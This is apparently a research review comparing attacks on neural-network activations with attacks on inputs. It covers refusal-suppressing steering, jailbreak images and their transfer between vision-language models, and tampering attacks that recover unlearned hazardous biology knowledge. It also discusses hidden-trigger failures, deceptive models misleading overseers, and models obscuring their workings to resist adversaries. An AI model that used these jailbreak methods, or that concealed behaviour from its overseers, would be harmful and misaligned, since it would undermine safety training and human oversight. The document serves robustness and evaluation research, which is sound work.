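K is also often too large to help. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so ten layers that each at most double distances give a bound of 1,024. The true constant may be much smaller, but Sabour and colleagues' results show that it can't be small at CaffeNet's FC7 layer. A pixel change of 10/255 typically reduced the distance between the source's features and the guide's to at most 12% of its original value, so the source's features moved by at least 88% of that original distance. A latent budget that covers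 every such pixel change must be at least that large. Balls of that radius around the two images' features overlap, and g can't give a point in the overlap both correct labels. No choice of g can therefore meet the condition for such a pair, so training would have to change f.

The converse of the guarantee fails, and two dimensions are enough to see why. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = (10x₁, 0.1x₂),

which is multiplication by the diagonal matrix diag(10, 0.1). Start from x = (0, 0) with an l2 input budget of 0.1. The ball of allowed inputs becomes an ellipse in activation space, with semi-axes of 1 and 0.01. The largest stretching factor is K = 10, so the latent budget in the guarantee is Kε = 1. The latent ball is a disc of radius 1, and the ellipse fills only 1% of it. A latent attack can reach (0, 1), but an input attack would need x₂ = 10, a hundred times its budget.

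Suppose two classifiers are built on this f, the first correct as long as h₁ is below 0.5 and the second as long as h₂ is below 0.5. A latent attack defeats either one with a perturbation of length 0.5. An input attack defeats the first by moving x₁ to 0.05, well within the budget, but must move x₂ to 5 to defeat the second. The latent test gives both the same score, although the second is a hundred times more robust to input changes.

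If the latent budget is at most 0.01, any successful latent attack corresponds to a successful input attack within 0.1, because the disc of radius 0.01 lies entirely inside the ellipse. For latent perturbations of size between 0.01 and 1, whether there is a corresponding input attack within 0.1 depends on the perturbation's direction.

### Activations that no input produces

In that example, every activation vector comes from some input, though often a distant one. In real networks, many vectors may not come from any input. For instance, if two units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), at most one of them can be positive for any x, but a latent attack can set both to 1.

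Another reason is that a layer can have more values than the input. A CaffeNet input has 154,587 values, while Sabour and colleagues list 186,624 activations at its second convolutional layer. The inputs can therefore reach at most a 154,587-dimensional surface within the larger space, and most small perturbations to the activations leave that surface. Casper and colleagues regard this extra freedom as an advantage for training, because it may cover failures that developers can't find by searching over inputs.

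For language models, the reachable set is smaller still. With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, there are only finitely many prompts, so they can produce only finitely many activation vectors at any layer. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at every token to change the model's behaviour. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost surely matches none of the vectors that prompts can produce.

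The proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from some other prompt as a function of the model's parameters. With smooth activation functions, this function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume. Finding one choice of parameters where the distance isn't zero rules out the first case. An exact match then has probability zero if the initial parameters come from a continuous distribution. An earlier result extends this to trained models. The argument covers random steering vectors and vectors computed as the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

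However, the lack of an exact match is weak evidence about behaviour, because the same argument applies to a random perturbation a billionth as large, which would hardly change the model's output. How close a prompt can come to a match matters more, and the theorem doesn't establish that.

Experiments on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer partly address whether a prompt can reproduce the activations that steering produces. Mishra and colleagues used steering vectors that suppress refusals or induce an "evil" persona, and tested each on ten prompts. They searched token by token for a prompt that would reproduce the activations. The search recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations, but failed at the first token on steered ones, which were far from what any token in the vocabulary produced. The closest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which the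 model answered normally. The search covered only prompts of the original length, so a longer prompt might come closer.

A prompt can also produce the same behaviour through different activations. When the prompt included 32 or 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, one of the models stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from those produced by steering. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, forcing the response to begin with the word "Here" raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 3.8% to 92.8%, and steering raised it to 99.0%. After latent adversarial training, the same model complied with none of the requests under the "Here" attack but with 91.0% under steering. A model's failure under a latent attack is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular input attack will work on it.

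*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) examines the opposite possibility, that nearly every output has at least one input that produces it. It calls a family of networks almost always surjective if this holds for nearly every setting of the parameters. Chaining surjective blocks gives a surjective network, so one can check an architecture block by block. This doesn't contradict the result on prompts, because prompts form a finite set and a surjective map onto a continuous space needs a continuous range of inputs. Surjectivity also wouldn't make the two kinds of attack equivalent. The matrix diag(10, 0.1) is surjective, but the input that produces (0, 1) is a hundred times larger than the budget allows.

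### A latent budget has no fixed meaning

A pixel budget of 8/255 refers to a scale that everyone shares. Activations have no such scale. Multiply the output of f by a constant c, and have g divide by c before doing anything else:

f̃(x) = c · f(x) and g̃(h) = g(h/c).

The new network gives the same output as the old one for every input, so it is exactly as robust to input attacks. Under a latent attack, however,

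g̃(f̃(x) + δ) = g(f(x) + δ/c).

A latent perturbation of size ε in the new network has the same effect as one of size ε/c in the old network. With c = 100, the latent perturbation needed to defeat either classifier in the two-dimensional example rises from 0.5 to 50, although each classifier's output for any given input is unchanged.

The Lipschitz guarantee still holds after this change because K and the latent budget that the guarantee requires both grow by a factor of c. A budget loses its meaning only if it is given as a number without the scale of the representation.

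An ordinary network can rescale its activations during training without changing its final output. If the weights and biases in a layer of ReLU units double, the layer's outputs double, and halving the next layer's weights cancels the change. A network trained against a fixed latent budget can therefore take a shortcut by making its activations larger until the permitted perturbations no longer matter.

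Rescaling is the simplest way to change a representation without changing the function the network computes. Gupta and colleagues consider a more general way, in which a second network multiplies the first's representation by an invertible matrix Q⁻¹ and undoes this in its final layer. Perturbing the second network's representation by δ has the same effect as perturbing the first's by Qδ. Setting Q to the identity matrix divided by c gives the rescaling above. With Q = diag(10, 0.1), the representation in the two-dimensional example becomes the input itself, and the latent ball becomes the input ball. The same function can therefore have a latent ball of almost any ellipsoidal shape.

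Attacking a representation differs from attacking the input even when the representation loses no information. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns and can be reversed exactly. In *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces*, Awasthi, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks against l-infinity attacks on either the pixels or the DCT coefficients. The pixel-trained network kept 44.0% accuracy under pixel attacks and 27.3% under DCT attacks. The DCT-trained network kept 51.9% under DCT attacks but only 11.8% under pixel attacks. In its standard form the DCT acts as a rotation, which changes the perturbations an l-infinity budget allows but not those an l2 budget allows, as in the residual stream. Training within one l-infinity budget gives little protection against perturbations that only the other allows.

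A large latent distance can also be meaningless when no input could cause it. Sridhar studied a bird classifier that first predicts 312 attributes, such as beak shape, and then uses them to choose a species. Changing the chosen species took an attribute change of at least 0.46 without a new training penalty, and over 4,200 with it. But each attribute lies between 0 and 1, so no two attribute vectors can be more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. If any valid attribute vector gives a different species, a change of at most 17.7 is enough to reach it, so the figure of 4,200 can't measure resistance to any change an image could cause.

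### Normalising and clipping

One remedy is to measure each unit's perturbation relative to how much that unit normally varies. If sᵢ is the standard deviation of unit i across the data, the budget becomes

√(Σᵢ (δᵢ/sᵢ)²) ≤ ε.

Rescaling the representation multiplies δᵢ and sᵢ by the same constant, so it doesn't change which attacks fit within the budget. In the two-dimensional example, if both inputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the activations have standard deviations of 2 and 0.02. A normalised budget of 0.5 then allows exactly the ellipse that the input attack can reach.

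The match is exact only because f treats each coordinate separately. When f mixes its inputs, the budget must also account for correlations between units, by using the full covariance matrix instead of separate standard deviations. The budget is then unaffected by any invertible linear change to the representation. The perceptual distance and the style attack are unaffected only by changes in overall scale, because the first fixes activations at length 1 and the second limits changes to a factor of 1.5.

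Casper and colleagues tried normalised distances in their training experiments because different neurons can have very different ranges, but they found no clear difference from ordinary norms. They tried several budgets for each method, which compensates for overall scale, so their comparison mainly tests whether differences in range between neurons matter.

As another precaution, they clipped the perturbed activations after each attack to the range between the smallest and largest unperturbed activations in the current batch, using one range for all neurons. This stops the attack from producing values far larger than the network ever computes, but it barely constrains a neuron whose activations are usually small. If the inputs in the example run from −1 to 1, h₁ runs from −10 to 10 and h₂ from −0.1 to 0.1. A shared range of −10 to 10 still lets the attacker reach (0, 1), which separate ranges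 would prevent. But separate ranges would allow the impossible pair of ReLU activations, because each unit can equal 1 on its own.

A decoder is a stricter solution, because whatever the search finds must become a real image before it reaches the model. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) search over the compressed code of an image generator and decode the result. They found no principled way to translate a pixel budget into limits on the code, so they penalise the decoded image for every pixel that moves by more than 16/255. This soft penalty discourages larger changes but does not rule them out.

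### The computational saving

A representation attack computes f(x) once and then runs only g at each step, so it saves more computation when more of the network lies before the perturbation.

If f accounts for a share p of the computation, latent adversarial training with K attack steps costs about

1 + K(1 − p)

times as much as normal training, compared with K + 1 times for attacks on the input. With seven steps and a perturbation halfway through the network, that is 4.5 instead of 8.

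Casper and colleagues perturbed the third of 24 hidden layers in a text classifier. If each layer requires about the same amount of computation, p is one eighth, and seven steps would take 7.1 times as much computation as normal training, only 11% less than attacking the input. In their ImageNet classifier, they perturbed the activations after the last residual block, where only pooling and a final linear layer remain. Attacking there adds almost no computation, but it directly trains only that small remaining part of the network to tolerate δ. The earlier layers affect the result only through the representation they supply.

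## Do attacks on one model's representations work on another model?

An attacker can build an altered image using one model and try it on any other classifier that accepts images. A perturbation to activations is a list of numbers for one layer of one model. It fits another model only at a layer of the same width, and even there the numbers may represent something else.

Gupta and colleagues argue that this difference explains why images built to attack one vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures) had mostly failed on others, even though images altered to fool one classifier often fool other classifiers, and adversarial text often works on other language models. They hypothesize that input attacks can transfer between models, but representation attacks transfer only if the two models' representations happen to line up.

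### One function in two sets of coordinates

Their simplest case uses the change of coordinates described earlier, in which two networks compute exactly the same function. Network A turns an input into a representation φ(x) of H numbers and takes a weighted sum of them, with weights w called the readout:

f_A(x) = w · φ(x).

Network B has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the readout Qᵀw. The matrices cancel in its score, leaving wᵀφ(x), which is also network A's score. The two networks therefore agree on every input, including altered ones, so an input attack built on A does exactly the same damage to B.

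Adding an attack δ to A's representation changes A's score by w · δ. Adding the same δ to B's representation has the effect that adding Qδ would have in A, so B's score changes by w · (Qδ). The two changes are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, which for a rotation means that Q leaves the readout w unchanged. For example, suppose w = (3, 4) and the l2 budget is 0.1. The strongest attack on A is δ = (0.06, 0.08), which raises its score by 0.5. If Q is a quarter turn anticlockwise, then Qδ = (−0.08, 0.06), and B's score changes by −0.24 + 0.24 = 0.

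B is no more robust than A, though. The perturbation Q⁻¹δ = (0.08, −0.06) has the same length as δ and shifts B's score by the full 0.5, so the attack failed only because it was written in A's coordinates.

### What survives a random rotation

Gupta and colleagues then let Q be a uniformly random rotation, with reflections allowed. The strongest l2 attack on A points along w, and the share of its effect that carries over to B is

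R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. A random rotation sends w in a random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so R² averages 1/H. The average size of R is about √(2/(πH)).

Several language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have representations of 4,096 numbers. At that width the average size of R is 0.0125, so B's score typically moves by about 1.2% as much as A's. The sign is a coin toss, which means that half the time the attack pushes B's score in the direction the attacker didn't want. For larger ratios, the paper proves the bound

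Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

With t = 0.1 and H = 4,096, this is 2.6 × 10⁻⁹, so the probability of a ratio of 0.1 or more in either direction is below 3 in a billion.

By the paper's formula, the average harm falls only as 1/√H, where H is the dimension. Going from 64 dimensions to 4,096 cuts it by a factor of eight, from 0.1 to 0.0125. The paper describes the harm as falling exponentially with the dimension, but only the chance of exceeding a fixed ratio falls that fast.

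### Ten image classifiers

Independently trained networks don't differ by an exact rotation, so Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Each had about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. For each attack, the researchers optimised a single perturbation to make 20 images of one class be classified as another chosen class. They optimised it on one, three, five or seven networks at once, either in the pixels or in the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9, and then applied it unchanged to other networks.

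Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the new networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Activation perturbations also worked on the attacked networks but mostly failed on the new ones. Larger perturbation budgets strengthened them only on the attacked networks, and attacking more networks at once didn't help. Layer 1 was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks' representations have diverged little so close to the input.

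The comparison may overstate how well the pixel attacks transfer. Their l-infinity budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget was about eight times the usual 8/255. A perturbation that large can add recognisable parts of the target class to the image, and any accurate classifier should respond to them.

### Language models of equal width

Gupta and colleagues attacked language models' representations with soft prompts, each made of 80 freely chosen embedding vectors placed before a harmful request. They optimised the prompts on eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, grouped by width (2,048, 4,096 or 5,120). They repeated each attack five times and tried the resulting prompts on the other models in the group. A judge model scored how harmful and helpful the answers were.

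The soft prompts rarely affected another model. Their effects were also inconsistent on the model they were built for, which the paper lists as a limitation. The paper's results for text attacks come from earlier work on different models, so this experiment doesn't compare the two kinds of attack under equal conditions.

### When the coordinates match

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but leaves its representations in roughly the same coordinate system. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved checkpoints along the way, which gave 13 related models. Soft prompts built on one of these models consistently worked on the others, often as well as on the model they were built on.

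They then ran the same 100 texts through pairs of models and compared the activations. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 for every pair of related models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), separated the groups less well. It was above 0.99 for related models and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent ones, although the attacks failed between them.

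CKA compares how the inputs are arranged relative to each other. If the rows of a matrix A are one model's activations, the measure uses only the products AAᵀ, and rotating the activations to AQ leaves these unchanged, because AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) treats this invariance as desirable, since networks that differ only in the order of their units should count as the same. For predicting whether a representation attack will transfer unchanged, it discards the relevant information. (The formula that Gupta and colleagues give also omits the centring step, so a large average activation in each model could push the score towards 1 by itself.)

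Someone who can estimate the rotation between two models' representations can undo it. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed, for each word, the direction in a model's activations that most promotes that word. They used 6,000 words to fit a rotation between two language models, then applied it to the first model's directions for 300 other words. Adding the rotated directions to the second model's activations had 92% of the steering effect of directions mapped by the best unrestricted linear map. A rotated direction from a text-only Llama model made a vision-language model report an elephant in a photograph of a dog.

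*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) and *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) use fitted linear maps to transfer steering vectors between models of different widths. Steering vectors are not worst-case attacks, but they apply the same operation to a model's representations.

A direction becomes less effective when translated to another model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used neutral text to fit linear maps between three models. Directions used to detect a concept kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance in the new model. Directions used to change behaviour kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance. Fitting such a map requires reading both models' activations, and anyone with that access could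 usually attack the second model directly.

### The puzzle of the image jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 open models and optimised images to jailbreak either a single model or a group of eight. Every image worked on the models it was built for, but almost none worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model.

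Attacks transferred only between models that were near-copies of each other. When the models started from identical weights and differed slightly in training data, a transferred attack raised the harmfulness score of the answers from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% on the model originally attacked. Attacking eight near-copies of the target together raised the target's score close to the maximum, except when the target's training had used an extra stage.

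In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) found much the same with Chameleon, a model that converts images into tokens like those for text. Images built on its 7-billion-parameter version raised the rate of harmful answers on a LLaVA model from 8.8% to 10.0%, while the best text attack raised it to 41.3%. The images did not work on Chameleon's 30-billion-parameter version, and the rate with text attacks was only 6.3%.

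The change of model may not fully explain that failure. To obtain gradients, Rando and colleagues replaced the rounding step in Chameleon's image tokeniser with a smooth approximation. One type of image worked for 70% of prompts with the approximation and for none on the same model without it. A second type still had a 47.5% success rate without it.

In many vision-language models, a small network called a projector converts the vision encoder's output into vectors for the language model, and each model has its own projector. Gupta and colleagues propose that text is the real input to these models and an image acts like a perturbation to the activations. In their tests on 16 such models, text attacks built on two models succeeded on the other 14 at rates from 0% to 100%. The attacks succeeded more often when the target's language model came from the same family as the one they were built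 on.

The linear case doesn't establish this account. Two networks that computed the same function would respond identically to the same image, so the failed transfers mean that the models compute different functions on these unusual images. Gupta and colleagues provide more direct evidence for the projector's role. They optimised the vectors after the projector, using only the language model, and those attacks did transfer, even though the models' vectors for ordinary images were dissimilar at that stage. This fits the algebra, in which the effect of δ on B depends only on B's readout. Similar language models can react to an added vector in the same way even if their projectors send them different vectors for the same photograph.

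### Using features to find an input that transfers

Feature-guided input attacks use one model's representation and often transfer better than attacks on its output. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, trained small classifiers to estimate, from a network's intermediate features, how likely an image is to belong to a given class. They then altered the pixels by up to 16/255 to raise that estimate for a target class. The table gives the share of ImageNet images that other networks assigned to the target class when the attack was built on a DenseNet-121:

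| What the attack optimised | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Output, with PGD | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Output, with momentum | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Intermediate features | 15.5% | 18.1% |
| Intermediate features, plus distance from the original features | 29.0% | 30.9% |

Attacks on middle layers worked best. Attacks on early layers caused many errors but rarely the intended one. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that early features don't yet capture classes, while late features are specific to one network. The source network also matters. In a smaller test, attacks built on a VGG-19 reached the target class only 2.3% of the time.

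Newer attacks are better at causing any error. In the comparison by Shaar and colleagues, a feature-level attack called P2FA, built on a ResNet-50, fooled eight other networks 81.3% of the time on average, but fooled a vision transformer only 39.4% of the time.

These results are compatible with the failure of representation attacks because the attacker delivers pixels. Suppose an altered image has the same representation in A as a guide image x′, so that φ(x + δ) = φ(x′). Multiplying both sides by Q⁻¹ gives

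Q⁻¹φ(x + δ) = Q⁻¹φ(x′),

so the two images also have the same representation in B. Network B translates the attack into its own coordinates simply by processing the image.

The same approach now works on commercial vision-language models. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered images by up to 16/255 so that their features in five open models matched those of a different picture. Six closed models then described the altered images as showing the other picture's subject 75.0% of the time on average. Five newer models, tested in August 2026, did so 66.7% of the time.

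The aim was to produce a wrong description, which probably transfers more easily than a jailbreak. A wrong description only requires vision encoders to make similar mistakes, while an image jailbreak has to override the language model's training through the projector. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) supports the claim about wrong descriptions. In its tests on captioning and visual questions, transfer depended mainly on the vision encoder, and sharing a language model helped little.

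### What the linear case leaves out

Real models compute different functions, so even input attacks need not transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) constructs a task on which they fail to transfer between linear and quadratic models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compares 20 open language models using over 10,000 adversarial prompts. A prompt was more likely to transfer if it was strong against the source model and if both models represented the same harmless prompts as similar. Rotating a model's representations does not change this similarity measure, as one would expect of a measure that predicts whether input attacks transfer.

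A uniformly random rotation also describes some networks poorly, because one can reorder the units in a ReLU layer without changing what the network computes, but can't rotate the layer freely. If B is A with its units shuffled at random, the average transfer ratio is the square of the mean weight in w divided by the mean squared weight. For a readout with half its weights equal to 1 and half equal to 0, this average is 0.5 in any number of dimensions.

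Deep networks also have no single readout w. For a small δ, the gradient of everything after the perturbed layer takes its place, and this gradient changes from input to input. For a large δ, the formula no longer holds, and a perturbation in an irrelevant direction may still disrupt the network enough to cause errors. The theory therefore applies better to attacks aimed at a particular output than to attacks where any error counts as success.

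### Testing a closed model

An outside tester can't add a perturbation to a closed model's activations. The tester can run a latent attack on an open substitute, but the result is weak evidence about the closed model, which may be just as fragile in other directions. To measure that fragility, the developer has to run the attack or give someone else access. If the closed model is a fine-tuned version of an open one, a perturbation found on the open model may well work unchanged, but only for someone who can write to the closed model's embeddings or activations.

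Input attacks built on open models are a practical way to test another model, and feature-guided attacks are among the strongest for images. But a low success rate may only mean that the attack was weak. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest earlier method that Jia and colleagues tried succeeded 25.0% of the time, while their own method succeeded 55.7% of the time on the same images.

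## What can a search inside a model reveal that a search over inputs cannot?

A developer who can change a model's activations can look for failures that no tester knows how to trigger. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, gives an extreme example. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has found. A model could behave well on every input except one containing those primes. A tester searching over inputs would have to factor the number to discover the problem, which might otherwise appear years later, once somebody else had factored it.

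Any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce would work as a trigger. Hubinger also mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. In 2019 nobody knew whether a proof existed, so a tester could not have shown that a triggering input existed.

Running more tests helps less than one might expect, even against failures that happen at random. Suppose a model fails on each input with some fixed probability, every value of that probability was equally plausible at the start, and n test inputs produced no failures. The chance of at least one failure in the next m inputs is then

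m / (m + n + 1).

After a million clean tests, the estimated chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 inputs and about 50% over the next million. This estimate assumes that the test inputs resemble the inputs the model will receive in use, and a trigger that appears only in use breaks that assumption.

### Describing an input instead of producing it

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary only has to describe an input on which the model would fail, not produce one. The description, called a pseudo-input, might be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer judges whether the model would behave acceptably on an input that fit the description, and training penalises the model if it would not.

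Some descriptions are unfair. No model can behave well on "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", because the description already includes the failure. Christiano's version bans descriptions like this. Hubinger instead weights each description by how likely it is to come true. For any description α,

P(α) · P(failure | α) ≤ P(failure).

The left side is the probability that an input in use fits the description and the model fails on it. If one input in a million fits the description, and the model fails on 90% of those, the product is about nine failures in ten million inputs. The adversary looks for the description with the largest product, and that product becomes the penalty.

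The two sides are equal whenever α covers every input on which the model fails. A reader of Hubinger's post pointed out that even "any input at all" meets this condition. But then the adversary contributes nothing, and the overseer has to estimate the overall failure rate unaided. So even with the relaxation, someone still has to predict how the model would respond to inputs that nobody has.

Hubinger gives this task to an amplified version of the model itself, meaning the model helped by, for example, people and tools for inspecting its internals. This is circular, since a misaligned model might mislead its own overseer. One suggested remedy is to build the overseer from an older version of the model that people already trust. Hubinger also wants the overseer to stay uncertain about any model it can't see into, so that an opaque model never passes by default. It is then hard to find a capable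 model that is transparent enough to pass, and Hubinger thinks the approach has little chance without a method for making one.

Another reader objected that training against the overseer's judgement could teach a model to look acceptable without being acceptable. Hubinger agreed that this was a main concern, but replied that the overseer only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then the problem is ordinary overfitting, which he considered solvable.

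### The Agent and the Surgeon

Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, replaces the description with a change to the model's activations. The model in training is the Agent and its adversary is the Surgeon. Each round has three steps:

1. The Agent processes an input and computes its activations and its output.
2. The Surgeon searches for a change to the activations that makes the Agent's loss high.
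3. Training updates the Agent to lower that loss, treating the Surgeon's change as a constant.

This is the adversarial training loop with δ applied to the activations instead of the input. The Surgeon can be as simple as a gradient attack. Jermyn prefers a simple Surgeon because a complicated one might have its own goals.

The RSA example shows why the internal search might be easier. Let s be an activation that equals 1 when the input contains the factors and 0 otherwise, and let the loss be 0.1 + 10s. Almost any small change to the input leaves s at 0, so the gradient with respect to the input is zero and gives PGD no search direction. The gradient with respect to s is 10 on every input, so an attacker who can edit activations can find s and set it to 1 without factoring anything.

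The Surgeon wins trivially unless it is limited. If the goal is a language model that never writes the word "kill", the Surgeon can always push the last layer's activations towards that word. Jermyn would keep the Surgeon out of the last few layers, let it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and cap the size of each change. If the Surgeon still has too much freedom, this is at least easy to notice, because the Agent never improves.

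These limits can bring back the original difficulty. A commenter on Jermyn's post imagined an activation that is small on ordinary inputs and very large when the factors are present. Suppose it must reach 50 to cause misbehaviour, and the cap on each change is 5. The Surgeon then has to adjust many earlier activations to drive this one up, and might only be able to do that by imitating an input containing the real factors. The commenter suggested one shared budget instead of a cap on each activation. In a layer of 4,096 units, an l-infinity cap of 5 permits a perturbation with an l2 length of 320 but can't move any single unit by 50, whereas an l2 budget of 50 can. Jermyn agreed and added that the budget should depend on the size of the Agent's weights, which would partly address the problem that a latent budget has no fixed meaning.

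Another commenter doubted that selectively changing the internal state is any easier than finding an adversarial input. Whether it is easier depends on how the model is built. In the example, it is easier because the hard part, recognising the factors, happens before the switch, so a perturbation can flip the switch directly. If the model instead used the two primes as a key to decode its harmful instructions, it would have no such switch, and any perturbation that didn't supply the key would produce nonsense.

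Jermyn worried about this kind of encryption, and a reader asked whether the training would encourage it. An Agent can withstand the Surgeon by becoming safe or by making its workings too obscure for the Surgeon to exploit. Jermyn agreed that there is pressure towards concealment but hoped that training would produce real robustness more easily. A stronger Surgeon would help, but Jermyn also wants it to be simple enough for people to understand, and nobody in the discussion showed that a Surgeon can be both. Jermyn says the method can't rescue a model that is already robustly deceptive, so it has to start early in training.

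Comparing the Surgeon with Hubinger's product shows a further weakness. If the Surgeon flips a switch and the Agent misbehaves, that is evidence about P(failure | α), where α means "the switch is on". It is not evidence about P(α), the probability that an input will turn the switch on, because the Surgeon could flip a switch that no input can reach.

### How much can an attacker write into the activations?

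An attack on activations can succeed without finding any hidden flaw, because activations can hold far more information than tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 16 bits, while an activation vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits.

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured how much of a model's output an attacker can control by changing its activations. The number of output tokens the attacker could force grew in proportion to the number of token positions whose activations they controlled, and in some cases reached about 1,000. Attacks on activations were much stronger than attacks on tokens, but each bit the attacker controlled determined a similar amount of output in both cases. Much of the extra strength therefore comes from the larger space of possible activations. Forcing a model to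 print a particular paragraph is not evidence that the paragraph was stored in the model, because the attacker supplied it.

One way to avoid this is to use the same perturbation for every question, as *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did for this reason. If the perturbation makes the model choose the same option every time, the model scores about 25% on a four-option test. To score much higher on questions that weren't used to build the perturbation, the model has to use knowledge it already contains.

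### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues tested unlearning, which is meant to remove a particular body of knowledge from a trained model. They applied eight unlearning methods to the hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model. Eight checkpoints from each method, plus one publicly released model, gave them 65 models. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test.

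Each model faced five input attacks and six "tampering" attacks. Two of the tampering attacks perturbed activations, one at the embeddings and one at the fifth layer, within an l2 budget. The other four changed the weights, by deleting the least important 15% of them or by fine-tuning the model briefly, in one case on unrelated encyclopedia text. These are some of the scores, using the best checkpoint for each method:

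| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM (imitates a model ignorant of the subject) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting (moves the subject's representations to unrelated directions) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU (disrupts activations on the subject) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
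| TAR (trains against simulated fine-tuning) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering restored 40 points after representation rerouting, while prompts restored only two. Someone who tested only with prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. TAR resisted tampering best, but its models could barely write fluently, scoring 12% on a conversation test, compared with 78% for the original model.

Fine-tuning was especially effective at recovering the knowledge, and it raises an obvious worry, because a model fine-tuned on hazardous material might be learning it afresh. Some of the runs did use such material. However, a single update on a small sample of non-hazardous biology text raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. So little harmless text can't have taught the model the missing subject, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. (The paper says that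 all its fine-tuning took 16 steps or fewer, but its appendix lists four settings with 25 or 50. The single-step result doesn't depend on this.)

Che and colleagues also tested whether evaluators could use tampering to anticipate input attacks that nobody has invented yet. They treated their five input attacks as stand-ins for unknown ones. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning raised the score at least as much as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a private attack, which most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

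So fine-tuning gave a conservative estimate of what input attacks could achieve, though the private attack produced five exceptions. The success of embedding and latent attacks, which perturb activations, correlated with that of input attacks. This helped to rank models but did not give an upper limit on what a prompt could do. The correlations were weaker for the private attack, and only pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text still clearly predicted its success.

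Including tampering attacks only modestly improved predictions of worst-case input vulnerability. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual vulnerability was 0.77 using input attacks alone and 0.83 when tampering attacks could be included. Input attacks already predict each other well, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering results on WMDP-Bio also poorly predicted results on a different set of biology tests from the institute, so they may not carry over to new tasks.

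All 65 models descend from one base model, and each method's checkpoints come from a single training run, so the effective sample is closer to eight methods than to 65 independent models. In a parallel experiment on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to beat the input attacks, but the sample was too small to establish a correlation.

The comparison also partly addresses a commenter's doubt that an internal search is easier. Each activation attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the model. GCG, a gradient-guided search over tokens, took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes and a few dozen backward ones. But BEAST, another token search, needed only 630 forward passes, so whether the internal search takes less compute depends on which input attack it is compared with.

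### What a successful attack shows

A successful search inside a model can mean that the model has a capability it seemed to lack, that some input would make it fail, or only that the perturbation damaged the computation. The unlearning results are good evidence of capability. Damage can't produce correct answers, and the same attacks raised the original model's score by at most five points, so they don't make just any model better at the test. They raised the ELM model's score from 24% to 71%, almost exactly the original model's score before any attack, as one would expect if ELM had hidden the knowledge without erasing it.

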